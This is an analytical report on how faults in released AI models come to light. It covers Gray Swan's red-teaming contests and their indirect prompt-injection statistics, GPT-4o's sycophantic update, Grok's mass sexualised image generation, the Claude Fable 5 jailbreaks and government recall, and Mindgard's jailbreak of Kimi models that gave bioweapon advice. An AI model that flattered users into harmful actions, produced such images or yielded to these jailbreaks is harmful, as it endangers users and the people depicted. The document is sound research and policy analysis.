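Gray Swan, a security company founded by two Carnegie Mellon professors, has since run such contests regularly. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one on AI agents, which the company ran with the UK's AI Security Institute from March 8 to April 6, 2025. Agents are models connected to tools that let them do things such as send emails or make purchases. The contest put 22 models into 44 simulated jobs, such as a clerk with access to patients' medical records, and gave each job rules to follow. Participants tried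 to make the agents leak private data, take forbidden actions, produce banned content or pursue goals that conflicted with their instructions. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts for a share of $171,800 in prizes. More than 62,000 succeeded, and every model failed at least once on every kind of target behaviour.

Indirect attacks, which put malicious instructions in outside material that the agent reads, such as a web page, worked in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. Automated judges scored the entries first, and the UK and US government institutes handled appeals.

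About 3.4% of attempts succeeded, thousands of times the rate for the weapons classifiers. At that rate, the formula gives a single tester a 97% chance of success within 100 attempts, so far fewer than 2,000 people could have shown that these agents could be broken. The large crowd was useful because it covered hundreds of combinations of model and job and produced many working attacks. The organisers put 4,700 of these attacks in a private benchmark and tested 19 models on it. Most models, including newer ones that had not been in the contest, broke the rules for nearly every behaviour within 10 to 100 attempts.

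Several of the 22 models in the contest had not yet been released, and the organisers hid the models' names, so participants could not tell which ones they were attacking. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the sponsors. A developer can therefore have a couple of thousand outsiders attack a secret model before release. However, the participants worked only in a simulated workplace and with the models' safeguards on.

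These contests have continued. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, lists six rounds of Gray Swan's contest on indirect attacks between late 2025 and August 2026, with government institutes and several large developers as partners. The newest contest on Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of test results, ran from November 16 to 27, 2026. It drew 4,508 testers, who sent 5.7 million messages and broke a model 157,308 times. About one in four testers (1,179) broke a model at least once. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open model from Nvidia.

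In early December 2026 the tracker held 78 model reports on 17 benchmarks, along with results from 19 contests since September 2024. Gray Swan's researchers write the benchmarks and run new releases on them, so much of the tracker is post-release testing by a small professional team using crowdsourced attacks. In tests of safeguards against chemical misuse, single attempts succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% against Gemini 4 Neon. These rates are much higher than one in 100,000 mainly because Gray Swan counts much smaller failures than a jailbreak that gets a model to answer most of a set of detailed weapons questions.

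### Who runs the contests

Gray Swan sells testing, and its customers include the companies whose models it ranks. Forbes BiH's *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* (in Bosnian, May 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and ByteDance among the laboratories Gray Swan works for. The company uses attacks from the contests to train Shade, which attacks AI systems automatically, and Cygnal, a filter that blocks harmful requests and answers. Its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

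Gray Swan's interests conflict, because alarming results help it sell filters and favourable ones please its customers. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports Gray Swan's response that it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls their conclusions. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places on its test of cheating, with GPT-6.2 Astra cheating least. That ranking could easily be accurate, but it would be more convincing from an organisation without such ties.

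An outside group can get useful results without a crowd or a contest. In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI ran 1,500 automated and expert-designed attacks against each of four released models, using publicly documented techniques. Its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reports 448 distinct universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and 249 in Gemini 3.1 Pro. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. The same search found none in GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5, although a jailbreak in Fable 5 had been reported the month before. By the formula, 1,500 failed attacks rule out only a success rate above about one in 500 for attacks of that kind.

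## Flattery in GPT-4o and sexualised images from Grok: two faults that users exposed

Unlike Anthropic's bounty testers and Gray Swan's contestants, most people who use a released model aren't trying to make it fail, but they run into faults anyway. In April 2025 users noticed that an update had made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. From late December 2025, users of the social network X found that its chatbot, Grok, would turn photographs of real people into sexualised images. X took 16 days to announce a broad restriction, and by then Grok had made millions of these images.

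### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, made it sycophantic, or too eager to please. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

The flattery came from training, which uses scores called reward signals to make the model more likely to write answers that score well. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer agreeable replies. OpenAI believes that this signal and several other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

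OpenAI checked the update in four ways before release. It ran the model on test questions about mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Its own experts talked to the model at length, in what staff call "vibe checks". Its safety tests mainly covered direct harm by malicious users, but also how the model answered people in high-stakes situations, such as those asking about suicide. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of ordinary users and measured their reactions.

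The results on the test questions were generally good, and the users in the small trial seemed to like the update. Some of the experts said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged flattery. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but none of its pre-launch tests measured it. The company released the update on the basis of the favourable figures, despite a few experts' impressions, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

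The small trial weakens the case for relying on real users to find faults, because the users in it tried the flattering model and approved of it. A thumbs-up records whether one reply pleased someone, and flattery often does. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first and shorter account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and neglected how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Users exposed the fault only after the full release, when there were far more of them and they could complain in their own words.

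OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. OpenAI doesn't give the date of the first complaint. The company watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before any conversation, to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

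Some users had been testing the model deliberately. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, Bloomberg reported that a user who pretended to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them. The user did not need a jailbreak.

### Grok's image editing on X

Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok and owned X when the trouble began. When a user asked Grok's X account to alter a photograph, it posted the result publicly. The new editing feature launched on December 29, 2025, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), in the New York Times, traces the surge to December 31, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok had posted 311,762 images in the nine days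 before that, and it posted more than 4.4 million in the next nine.

People complained almost immediately. On Friday, January 2, Reuters counted 102 requests in ten minutes for Grok to put people in bikinis, DW reported. X's safety account gave the first official response on Saturday, after nearly a week of backlash. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) reports that the account blamed users for prompting Grok to make illegal images of children and threatened to suspend them, but announced no change to Grok. Three days later, X's head of product celebrated the highest engagement in the platform's history without mentioning the images.

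X first restricted the feature on January 8 or 9 (reports differ), when it limited image creation to paying users. Conger and colleagues found that this greatly reduced the number of images, but weeks later The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) reported that non-subscribers could still edit images. On January 14 X announced that Grok's account would no longer show real people in revealing clothing, even for paying users. After that, Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still showed people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and its separate app and website went on making sexual images in private.

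Ofcom (2026), the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X on January 5 and opened a formal investigation a week later. California's attorney general opened one on January 14 and the European Commission on January 26. Several countries banned Grok, according to The Journal. This pressure probably hastened the fix, since X widened its restrictions after investigations had begun in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States.

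Regulators have taken much longer to decide whether X broke the law. Ofcom's case was still open when its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was last updated on October 14, and Ofcom had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

### How many images Grok made

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse, used an AI tool to classify a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok posted between December 29 and January 8. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the tool classed 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised, and that 101 of those, about 0.5% of the sample, appeared to show children. Scaled up to all 4.6 million images, these counts give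 an estimated 3,002,712 sexualised images, including 23,338 that appeared to show children.

Sampling error could shift the 3 million estimate by only about 30,000 either way. The estimate for children is based on 101 images, so sampling error alone gives it a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The definition of a sexualised image matters more. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out that the Center counted people in underwear or swimwear as well as sexual poses, and that it didn't look at the prompts. The total therefore includes pictures of invented people and pictures that the people in them may have wanted, so it isn't a count of victims.

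Other researchers, using different methods, got numbers lower than the Center's average of 273,000 a day but on the same scale. Conger and colleagues ran two AI models over 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand, and estimated that at least 41% of Grok's posts over nine days, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. That is about 200,000 a day. According to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026), the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexualised images an hour on one day in early January, or about 160,000 that day.

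Neither X nor xAI responded when the Times asked for comment on the estimates. X had said the week before that it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. Musk sued the Center in 2023 over its research into hate speech on X. A court dismissed the case, but his appeal was pending in January 2026.

### What each day of delay added

The harm a fault does before its repair is roughly the rate of harm multiplied by the time it takes people to notice the fault, report it and get it fixed:

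harm before repair ≈ r × (time to notice + time to report + time to fix)

Here r is the harm per day. At the Center's average rate, each extra day added about 273,000 sexualised images, including about 2,100 of children. The table applies these averages to four dates on which X could have stopped the feature. The second row uses three days because OpenAI began restoring the old GPT-4o three days after finishing the rollout.

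| When X stops the feature | Days | Sexualised images | Of these, children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After three days, OpenAI's pace | 3 | 820,000 | 6,400 |
| End of January 3, the day of X's first official response | 6 | 1.6 million | 12,700 |
| End of January 8, about when X limited the feature | 11 | 3.0 million | 23,300 |

Grok's output rose sharply after the first two days. It made about 4.6 million images over the eleven days, more than 4.4 million of them from December 31 onwards, so the first two days account for perhaps 200,000. If 65% were sexualised throughout, Grok made an average of nearly 320,000 sexualised images a day after Musk's post, and stopping the feature on December 30 would have prevented well over 90% of the total. The average rate over the whole period therefore understates how much a very early fix would have prevented.

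Users could see Grok's images as soon as it posted them, and they complained publicly on X, so noticing and reporting the fault took very little time. X had certainly heard the complaints by January 3, but it let the feature run for at least five more days. At the average rate, that added about 1.4 million sexualised images. A better channel for reporting flaws, like the one Longpre and colleagues built, would have saved little time here, because most of the delay came after the company knew.

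OpenAI was quicker partly because it could go back to an older version. X could have done something similar by switching off a feature that was only days old. Developers don't always control the last stage. A government order took Claude Fable 5 off the market in June 2026, and nobody can withdraw copies of open-weight models such as Kimi K2.6 and K3, so the time to fix them has no clear end.

The formula gives no total for GPT-4o because nobody has published a rate of harm. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so if one in 100,000 of them received a harmful reply, that would be 5,000 people. This rate is only an illustration, and the true number could be much smaller or much larger. OpenAI has records that would help determine it.

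### Harm that ended with the fix and harm that didn't

When OpenAI restored the old model, it removed the flattering one for all ChatGPT users. For most of them, the harm was probably limited to a few days of silly compliments. But anyone who had left a job or fallen out with their family because of the model's advice would still have to live with the result. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* discusses the update alongside a New York Times article about people whom a chatbot's answers sent "spiraling". Such stories show that lasting harm from agreeable chatbots is plausible, but attributing any of it to these few days in April would take more evidence.

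The images, by contrast, did not disappear when X changed Grok. On January 15, a day after the wider restriction, 29 of the 101 sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still public on X. Scaling up this count as the Center did for its other figures gives about 6,700 images. Engadget reports that anyone with an image's direct address could still open it after X removed the post. People may also have saved copies, which neither X nor xAI can delete.

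If Grok makes r images a day for D days, and each stays available for an average of L days, total exposure is r × D × L, measured in image-days. Fixing the model stops D from growing but doesn't reduce L, which depends on how quickly X takes images down and how many copies exist elsewhere. If all of the estimated 23,338 images of children stayed up, each further week would add about 160,000 image-days.

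How much a fast response helps depends on whether the harm can be undone. OpenAI could undo most of the damage from its update by reversing it, so finding the fault after release did little harm to most users. X could only prevent further images, and each day of delay left more people with sexualised images of themselves that they could not take back. Grok produced roughly 2,100 sexualised images of children on an average day, and about 600 of those were still public on January 15.

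### Would a test before release have caught them?

An outside tester who looked for flattery in GPT-4o would very probably have found it. The fault appeared in ordinary conversation, and comparing the old and new models' answers to the same personal questions would have revealed it. OpenAI's experts partly noticed it without looking for it, and after the rollback OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its pre-launch checks.

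It is much less likely that anyone would have asked an outsider to look. OpenAI arranges external red teaming for its most advanced models and for risky new kinds of product, and the April update was neither. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year, and it expected this one to be so subtle that it didn't announce it. The company mentions no outside testers in either of its accounts of the update. Even evaluators with early access mostly study dangerous abilities such as cyberattacks, and a contract to measure those would not have covered flattery.

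Detection was also only part of OpenAI's problem, because it released the model despite its experts' doubts. An outside evaluator with the right to publish might have been harder to overrule, though the decision would still have been OpenAI's. The company has since promised to treat problems with behaviour and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the figures look good, and said it planned to let volunteers try some updates early. It also conceded that its tests won't catch everything and that real use helps it spot subtle changes in tone. Both lessons seem right for a fault of this kind, which is mild for most people and easy to reverse.

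A tester would have needed very little skill to find the flaw in Grok, since users got these images with requests of a few ordinary words. Even if such a request had worked only one time in ten, by the formula for rare flaws a single tester would have had a 96% chance of at least one success in 30 attempts, which is an afternoon's work. A large crowd was not needed to discover the flaw, and it added harm, because each user who found the flaw made another image.

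Ofcom notes that possessing intimate images of children, including artificial ones, is a crime in Britain, so a tester who produced them while testing a model would need some legal protection. Testers could have avoided this problem by starting with photographs of consenting adults, because finding that the model undressed them on request would have been enough warning.

It is unclear whether X or xAI would have commissioned such a test. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) examines the three annual risk reports that X has filed under the Act, which requires very large platforms to assess the dangers of their own services. None of the reports mentioned Grok, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Internal documents reportedly put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025. Vergnolle concludes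 that the company removed Grok's guardrails or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. This may be too strong, as some of her evidence comes from unproven claims in lawsuits. But the company left the feature running for days after the results were widely seen, so it might not have held the feature back because of an evaluator's private report.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires a platform to send the Commission a special risk assessment before it deploys a feature with a critical impact on its risks, according to Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026). The Commission is investigating whether X did this for Grok. However, the platform writes the assessment itself, so X could have complied fully without any independent testing of the feature.

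The public's ability to expose the fault in Grok also depended on the images being visible. *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), by the unaffiliated group AI Forensics, analysed more than 20,000 images and found that 53% showed people in minimal clothing. It could come out on January 5, a week after the launch, because Grok had posted all the images in public. Nobody could do the same for images made in Grok's own app. Ofcom concluded that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images there either, because the UK's Online Safety Act does not generally cover what a chatbot produces for one person in private.

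Researchers have had trouble studying even public material. The head of technology research at the campaign group AlgorithmWatch says in Marsh, *Sexualized images on X*, that X blocked the group's work on sexualised images made without consent. The Commission had fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for restricting researchers' access to data.

After release, professional testers can find some faults that users miss. Ofcom announced in February 2026 that its researchers would audit X and Grok using its own accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). During its investigation, Ofcom also found that, under particular conditions, accounts without age checks could see pornography that X meant to restrict to adults. The flaw was unrelated to the reports about Grok, and X fixed it as soon as Ofcom raised it. Common Sense Media (2026), which assessed Grok's risks in January,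 criticised features that reward people for returning every day, such as "streaks" that unlock clothing for a virtual companion. A fault like that harms users slowly and in private, so it is unlikely to cause the kind of public outcry that exposed the sexualised images.

An EU ban on AI tools that digitally undress people took effect in the first week of December 2026, when the Commission's case against X had been open for more than ten months. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new rule as much as it needed to enforce the existing one, which required X to look for the danger before anyone was hurt. The case against X will give the first real indication of whether that duty has any effect in practice.

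## Claude Fable 5, June 2026: a model withdrawn three days after launch

In June 2026, the US government acted less than a day after hearing about a flaw in Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic switched the model off for every customer that evening. By comparison, X left Grok's image editing running for days after complaints began.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9, together with Claude Mythos 5, which runs on the same underlying model but has fewer safeguards. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend critical software, and released Fable 5 for general use. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 passes certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that at least 95% of sessions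 involved no such handover, but it expected the filters to block some harmless requests at first.

The safety of the public release depended heavily on these filters. In AISI's tests, early versions of Mythos 5 completed a simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts. AISI judged the model capable of attacking small, poorly secured networks once it had a way in.

### What testers found before launch

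Anthropic reported that the US government, AISI, private firms and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the main outside tests of the filters against hacking:

| Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | A few hours, then about two more days | A jailbreak for single questions, then partial success on longer tasks |
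| Gray Swan's public contest | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak, and two that each worked on one task |
| Gray Swan's private contest | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs | Five days adapting an earlier attack, and about five on a universal jailbreak | One difficult task and several simpler ones completed, but no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | About 20 hours on one task | No success |
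| ALICE | Not stated | No task completed, but inconsistent blocking of borderline requests |
| Unnamed partner | 30 publicly known jailbreaks | No harmful single request answered |

AISI's result was the most worrying. Its first jailbreak got the model to answer single questions on subjects such as finding and exploiting software flaws. Its testers then extended the method to multi-step tasks using tools, and sometimes got the model to carry out several harmful steps in a row. They could not reliably get it to finish a long task, but were working on changes that might make this possible. AISI warned that these were interim results from a shortened testing period. It also had to adapt its methods to a new kind of test, so the time it took does not measure how strong the safeguards were.

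Anthropic maintained that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, and AISI did not claim one. But AISI had made progress towards one, with a method that covered several kinds of hacking question and had begun to work on longer tasks. Anthropic released the model while AISI was still testing, so nobody knew at launch whether AISI could complete the attack.

The more reassuring results have limits. Real attackers might use highly automated tools or go back a step after the filters block them, but participants in Gray Swan's contests could not. Participants in the public contest and most of the private firms attacked Opus 4.8, which had very similar safeguards, because Anthropic gave few outsiders access to Fable 5 itself. The private contest did use Fable 5, but by the formula for rare flaws, 2,000 failed attempts rule out only flaws more common than about one in 670. The unnamed partner got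 its perfect result using jailbreaks that were already public, whereas AISI developed its own.

Anthropic's automated attacker, a version of an older Claude model that doesn't refuse requests, got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7. The safeguards were much stronger than before, though AISI found that skilled people could still get past part of them.

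### Two separate claims of a jailbreak

Soon after the launch, Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous hacker known for jailbreaks, announced on X that they had "liberated" Fable 5 and posted screenshots of answers on hacking, chemistry and explosives. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. The company said that the hacker had bypassed the model's own refusals, but not the separate filters that guard against the worst misuse.

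A different flaw led to the government's order. Anthropic later stated that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers, and Axios and Fortune had already identified Amazon as the source. Some accounts confuse the two flaws. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, attributes the shutdown to "a single viral jailbreak".

Hall writes for 0DIN, a bug bounty company that tried its known jailbreaks on the new model. Eleven worked on the first day, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. The shutdown ended 0DIN's testing early, so the company regards 11 as a minimum. These are 0DIN's own figures, and a count of jailbreaks is little guide to how dangerous each one is. The figures do show that outsiders can quickly run old attacks against a new product.

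Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, sells access to Claude through its cloud service, and is a Glasswing partner, so it was not an ordinary user. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* reports that Amazon apparently took its findings to Anthropic first. Kahn (2026), in Fortune, found it unclear why Amazon had tested the safeguards or when it first contacted Anthropic. An Amazon spokesperson would say only that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks. The case is therefore good evidence that a well-equipped company can find a flaw quickly, but weaker evidence of what users with no ties to Anthropic would report.

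### The order of June 12

Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday, June 11, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times about the planned launch and that the government had not objected.

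Officials spent hours on Friday morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to a source at the company, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a national security threat it did not explain. President Trump approved the restriction, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*. Anthropic received a written order at 5:21 p.m., and customers had lost access by about 10 p.m.

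The order imposed export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls this the first use of export controls to restrict an AI model. Officials reportedly saw them as the quickest way to limit misuse while Anthropic dealt with the flaw, according to Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*.

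The government barred foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. It did not order Anthropic to cut off Americans, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality as people used the models, so it disabled both for everyone. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

Because Fable 5 was a closed model, Anthropic could recall it less than five hours after the written order. The recall also cut off people who had nothing to do with the flaw. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to the model, and those who lost access for more than two weeks included security staff who had been using it to repair software.

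A recall cannot undo what people did with a model before it was withdrawn. Anthropic could investigate past use of Fable 5 better than most developers could have, because it had required customers' data to be kept for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks. After Pliny's claim, it reviewed recent use and reported no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous material.

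### How serious the flaw was

The administration believed Amazon had reached parts of Mythos's abilities that threatened national security. An official told Axios that other models did not cause the same concern because none surpassed the level Mythos had set. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the order would never have come if the company had fixed the flaw or paused access.

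Anthropic considered the flaw narrow. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, described a few minor, already known software vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that recalling models for flaws like this would halt almost all releases by leading developers, since every safeguard in the industry has such flaws.

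Anthropic then reviewed the evidence for two weeks with the government and Amazon. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, but so could all eight other models Anthropic tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's admission that Fable 5 wrote this code seems to conflict with a claim that Windows Report attributed to the company in June, that its safeguards had kept the researchers from generating working exploit code.

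Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and has advised the US government, reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She concluded that Fable 5 had done ordinary defensive work, the kind every AI model needs to be able to do. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). About 100 security professionals, including Moussouris, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that withdrawing them hurt defenders most.

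The comparison with other models is Anthropic's best evidence, but it covers only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. According to Moussouris, Amazon used publicly known flaws and flaws it had planted itself, so it isn't surprising that weaker models found them too. The more important question for national security is whether the same jailbreak would have let Fable 5 find flaws that weaker models miss. Anthropic says the jailbreak exposed nothing unique to Mythos, but tests on known flaws cannot settle that on their own.

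Politics also makes the government's position harder to judge. Anthropic was already in dispute with the administration over AI regulation and the military use of its models, and the Pentagon had named it a supply-chain risk. Kahn cites an Axios report that officials regarded Moussouris as a "radical Democrat" and that her involvement may have helped prompt the controls. CNAS concluded on June 26, when Fable 5 was still offline, that the severity of the flaw "remains contested".

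If Anthropic was right, the recall did little for security, because models that could do the same work remained on the market. If the government was right, Anthropic had misjudged its own product and needed outside pressure to act. The government later let the same model return after one new filter and a set of promises, which lends some support to Anthropic, but the government also wanted those promises.

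### What changed before Fable 5 came back

On June 26 the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day.

The main technical change was a new filter that Anthropic developed with the government. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases and sends the request to Opus 4.8 instead. It also blocks more harmless requests during everyday coding. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the flaw and that any attempt would only make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic's figures suggest that she was wrong about whether the flaw could be fixed but right that a fix would have drawbacks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had already complained that the first version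 was too restrictive.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That is hard to reconcile with the emergency order the department issued two weeks earlier, though CAISI may have been judging the safeguards as a whole while the department may have been judging a single gap in them.

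Anthropic also promised US government evaluators earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with help from its own staff. It opened a programme on HackerOne for reports of hacking-related jailbreaks and set up a team to watch for such reports around the clock. So the flaw that Amazon reported after release led Anthropic to expand testing before release and improve the reporting of flaws found later.

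Anthropic also proposed a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft has five levels, from informational to critical. It scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools ranks as informational without further scoring. Amazon's flaw would probably rank at or near the bottom, based on Anthropic's account of it.

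AISI's jailbreak would score differently from Amazon's. It covered more kinds of hacking but took specialists to develop, whereas Amazon's was simple. Anthropic had published AISI's warning on launch day, but the government acted on Amazon's report, which by Anthropic's account described a narrower problem. A shared scale might have helped officials compare the two, though Anthropic has an interest in how the scale treats flaws like the one that led to its model's withdrawal. CNAS proposed similar criteria, but wanted CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce each jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and judge its severity.

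Testing before release had also pointed to the kind of weakness Amazon found. ALICE had reported that the filters blocked borderline requests inconsistently, and Anthropic later called Amazon's finding a borderline case. Anthropic had built its test tasks around clearly offensive work, such as writing ransomware, so its testers had less reason to pursue a weakness in routine defensive work.

Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical jailbreak of Fable 5.1, which it released in September. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to let AISI test the companion model, Claude Mythos 5.1, before release. People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the decision caused concern within the British government and at AISI.

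## Kimi K2.6 and K3: flaws found in models that can be downloaded

Anthropic could switch off Claude Fable 5 in one evening because it was a closed model. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, can't do that with its Kimi models because it publishes their weights and anyone can keep a copy. In July 2026 the British firm Mindgard found a way past the safeguards of two Kimi models. Mindgard says Moonshot took more than a month to respond, but even an immediate response could have fixed only part of the problem, because Moonshot can't change copies that people have already downloaded.

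### What Mindgard found

Mindgard, which tests the security of AI systems, got Kimi K2.6 and Kimi K3 Swarm to give advice on making biological weapons and carrying out assassinations. *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026), a bdnews24 article that draws on the BBC's reporting, quotes Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, as saying that a jailbroken Kimi would also give unprompted recommendations on other harmful subjects. Mindgard believed attackers could use a compromised K2.6 to run code on the computers behind it, connect to the internet and launch cyberattacks from those computers.

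Mindgard emailed Moonshot on July 27 and wrote again about a week later. It published its findings on September 12, 47 days after the first email. That is close to the 45 days that the CERT Coordination Center, a software security group at Carnegie Mellon University, normally allows before making a vulnerability public. Mindgard says it heard from Moonshot only after the BBC asked the company for comment in September.

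Moonshot told the BBC that it welcomed outside scrutiny, was conducting an internal review and was in discussion with Mindgard. It also told Mindgard by email that the models had refused most requests of this kind in its own tests. Even if that is true, it doesn't contradict Mindgard's findings. If a model refused 99% of attempts and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would still have a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. Jailbreakers also look for unusual inputs that the model doesn't refuse, which an average refusal rate hides.

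It is less clear how dangerous the answers were. Ghosh notes in *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations* that Mindgard did not establish that the advice would work. A model can write confident, detailed instructions that fail at the first step, and only people with the right expertise could tell. Mindgard therefore has good evidence that the safeguards failed, but not that the failure would have helped anyone build a weapon.

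Mindgard also has a commercial interest in results like these, because it sells security testing to companies that use AI and a news story about breaking a well-known model is good advertising. Lancaster University's *Major funding boost for Lancaster AI spin-out company* reports that Mindgard raised $30 million to expand its engineering, sales and marketing. Even so, Moonshot did not deny that the jailbreak worked when it replied to the BBC and Mindgard, and government testers separately found that K3's safeguards did little to stop hacking.

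### Which of the models have open weights

Both K2.6 and K3 are open-weight models, but Moonshot released K3 in two steps. It offered K3 on its own servers from July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. Moonshot published the weights as promised, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, a newsletter from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI.

"K3 Swarm" probably uses the same weights as K3. Chaos Labs' *Open Model Offensive Cyber* describes K3 as the model behind Kimi's Agent Swarm, a service in which many copies of a model work on a task in parallel. If Mindgard tested that service, people who download K3 get the model it tested without Moonshot's service around it.

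Mindgard therefore sent its first email on the last day of Moonshot's planned window for releasing K3's weights, when K2.6's weights were already public. Even a same-day reply would have come too late to change the K2.6 copies people had downloaded, and it could have helped with K3 only if Moonshot had delayed the release or had not yet published the weights.

### What Moonshot could and couldn't repair

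Refusal training is the only one of a hosted model's safeguards that comes with the weights. The developer can publish filters, but it can't make anyone run them.

| Remedy | On Moonshot's servers | In downloaded copies |
|---|---|---|
| Add a filter | Protects against misuse by all users at once | Works only if the person running the copy installs it |
| Retrain the model | Replaces the faulty version | Reaches only people who choose to switch |
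| Restrict tools, such as web access | Moonshot decides | The person running the copy decides |
| Investigate and suspend users | Moonshot can check accounts and records | Moonshot has no accounts or records to check |
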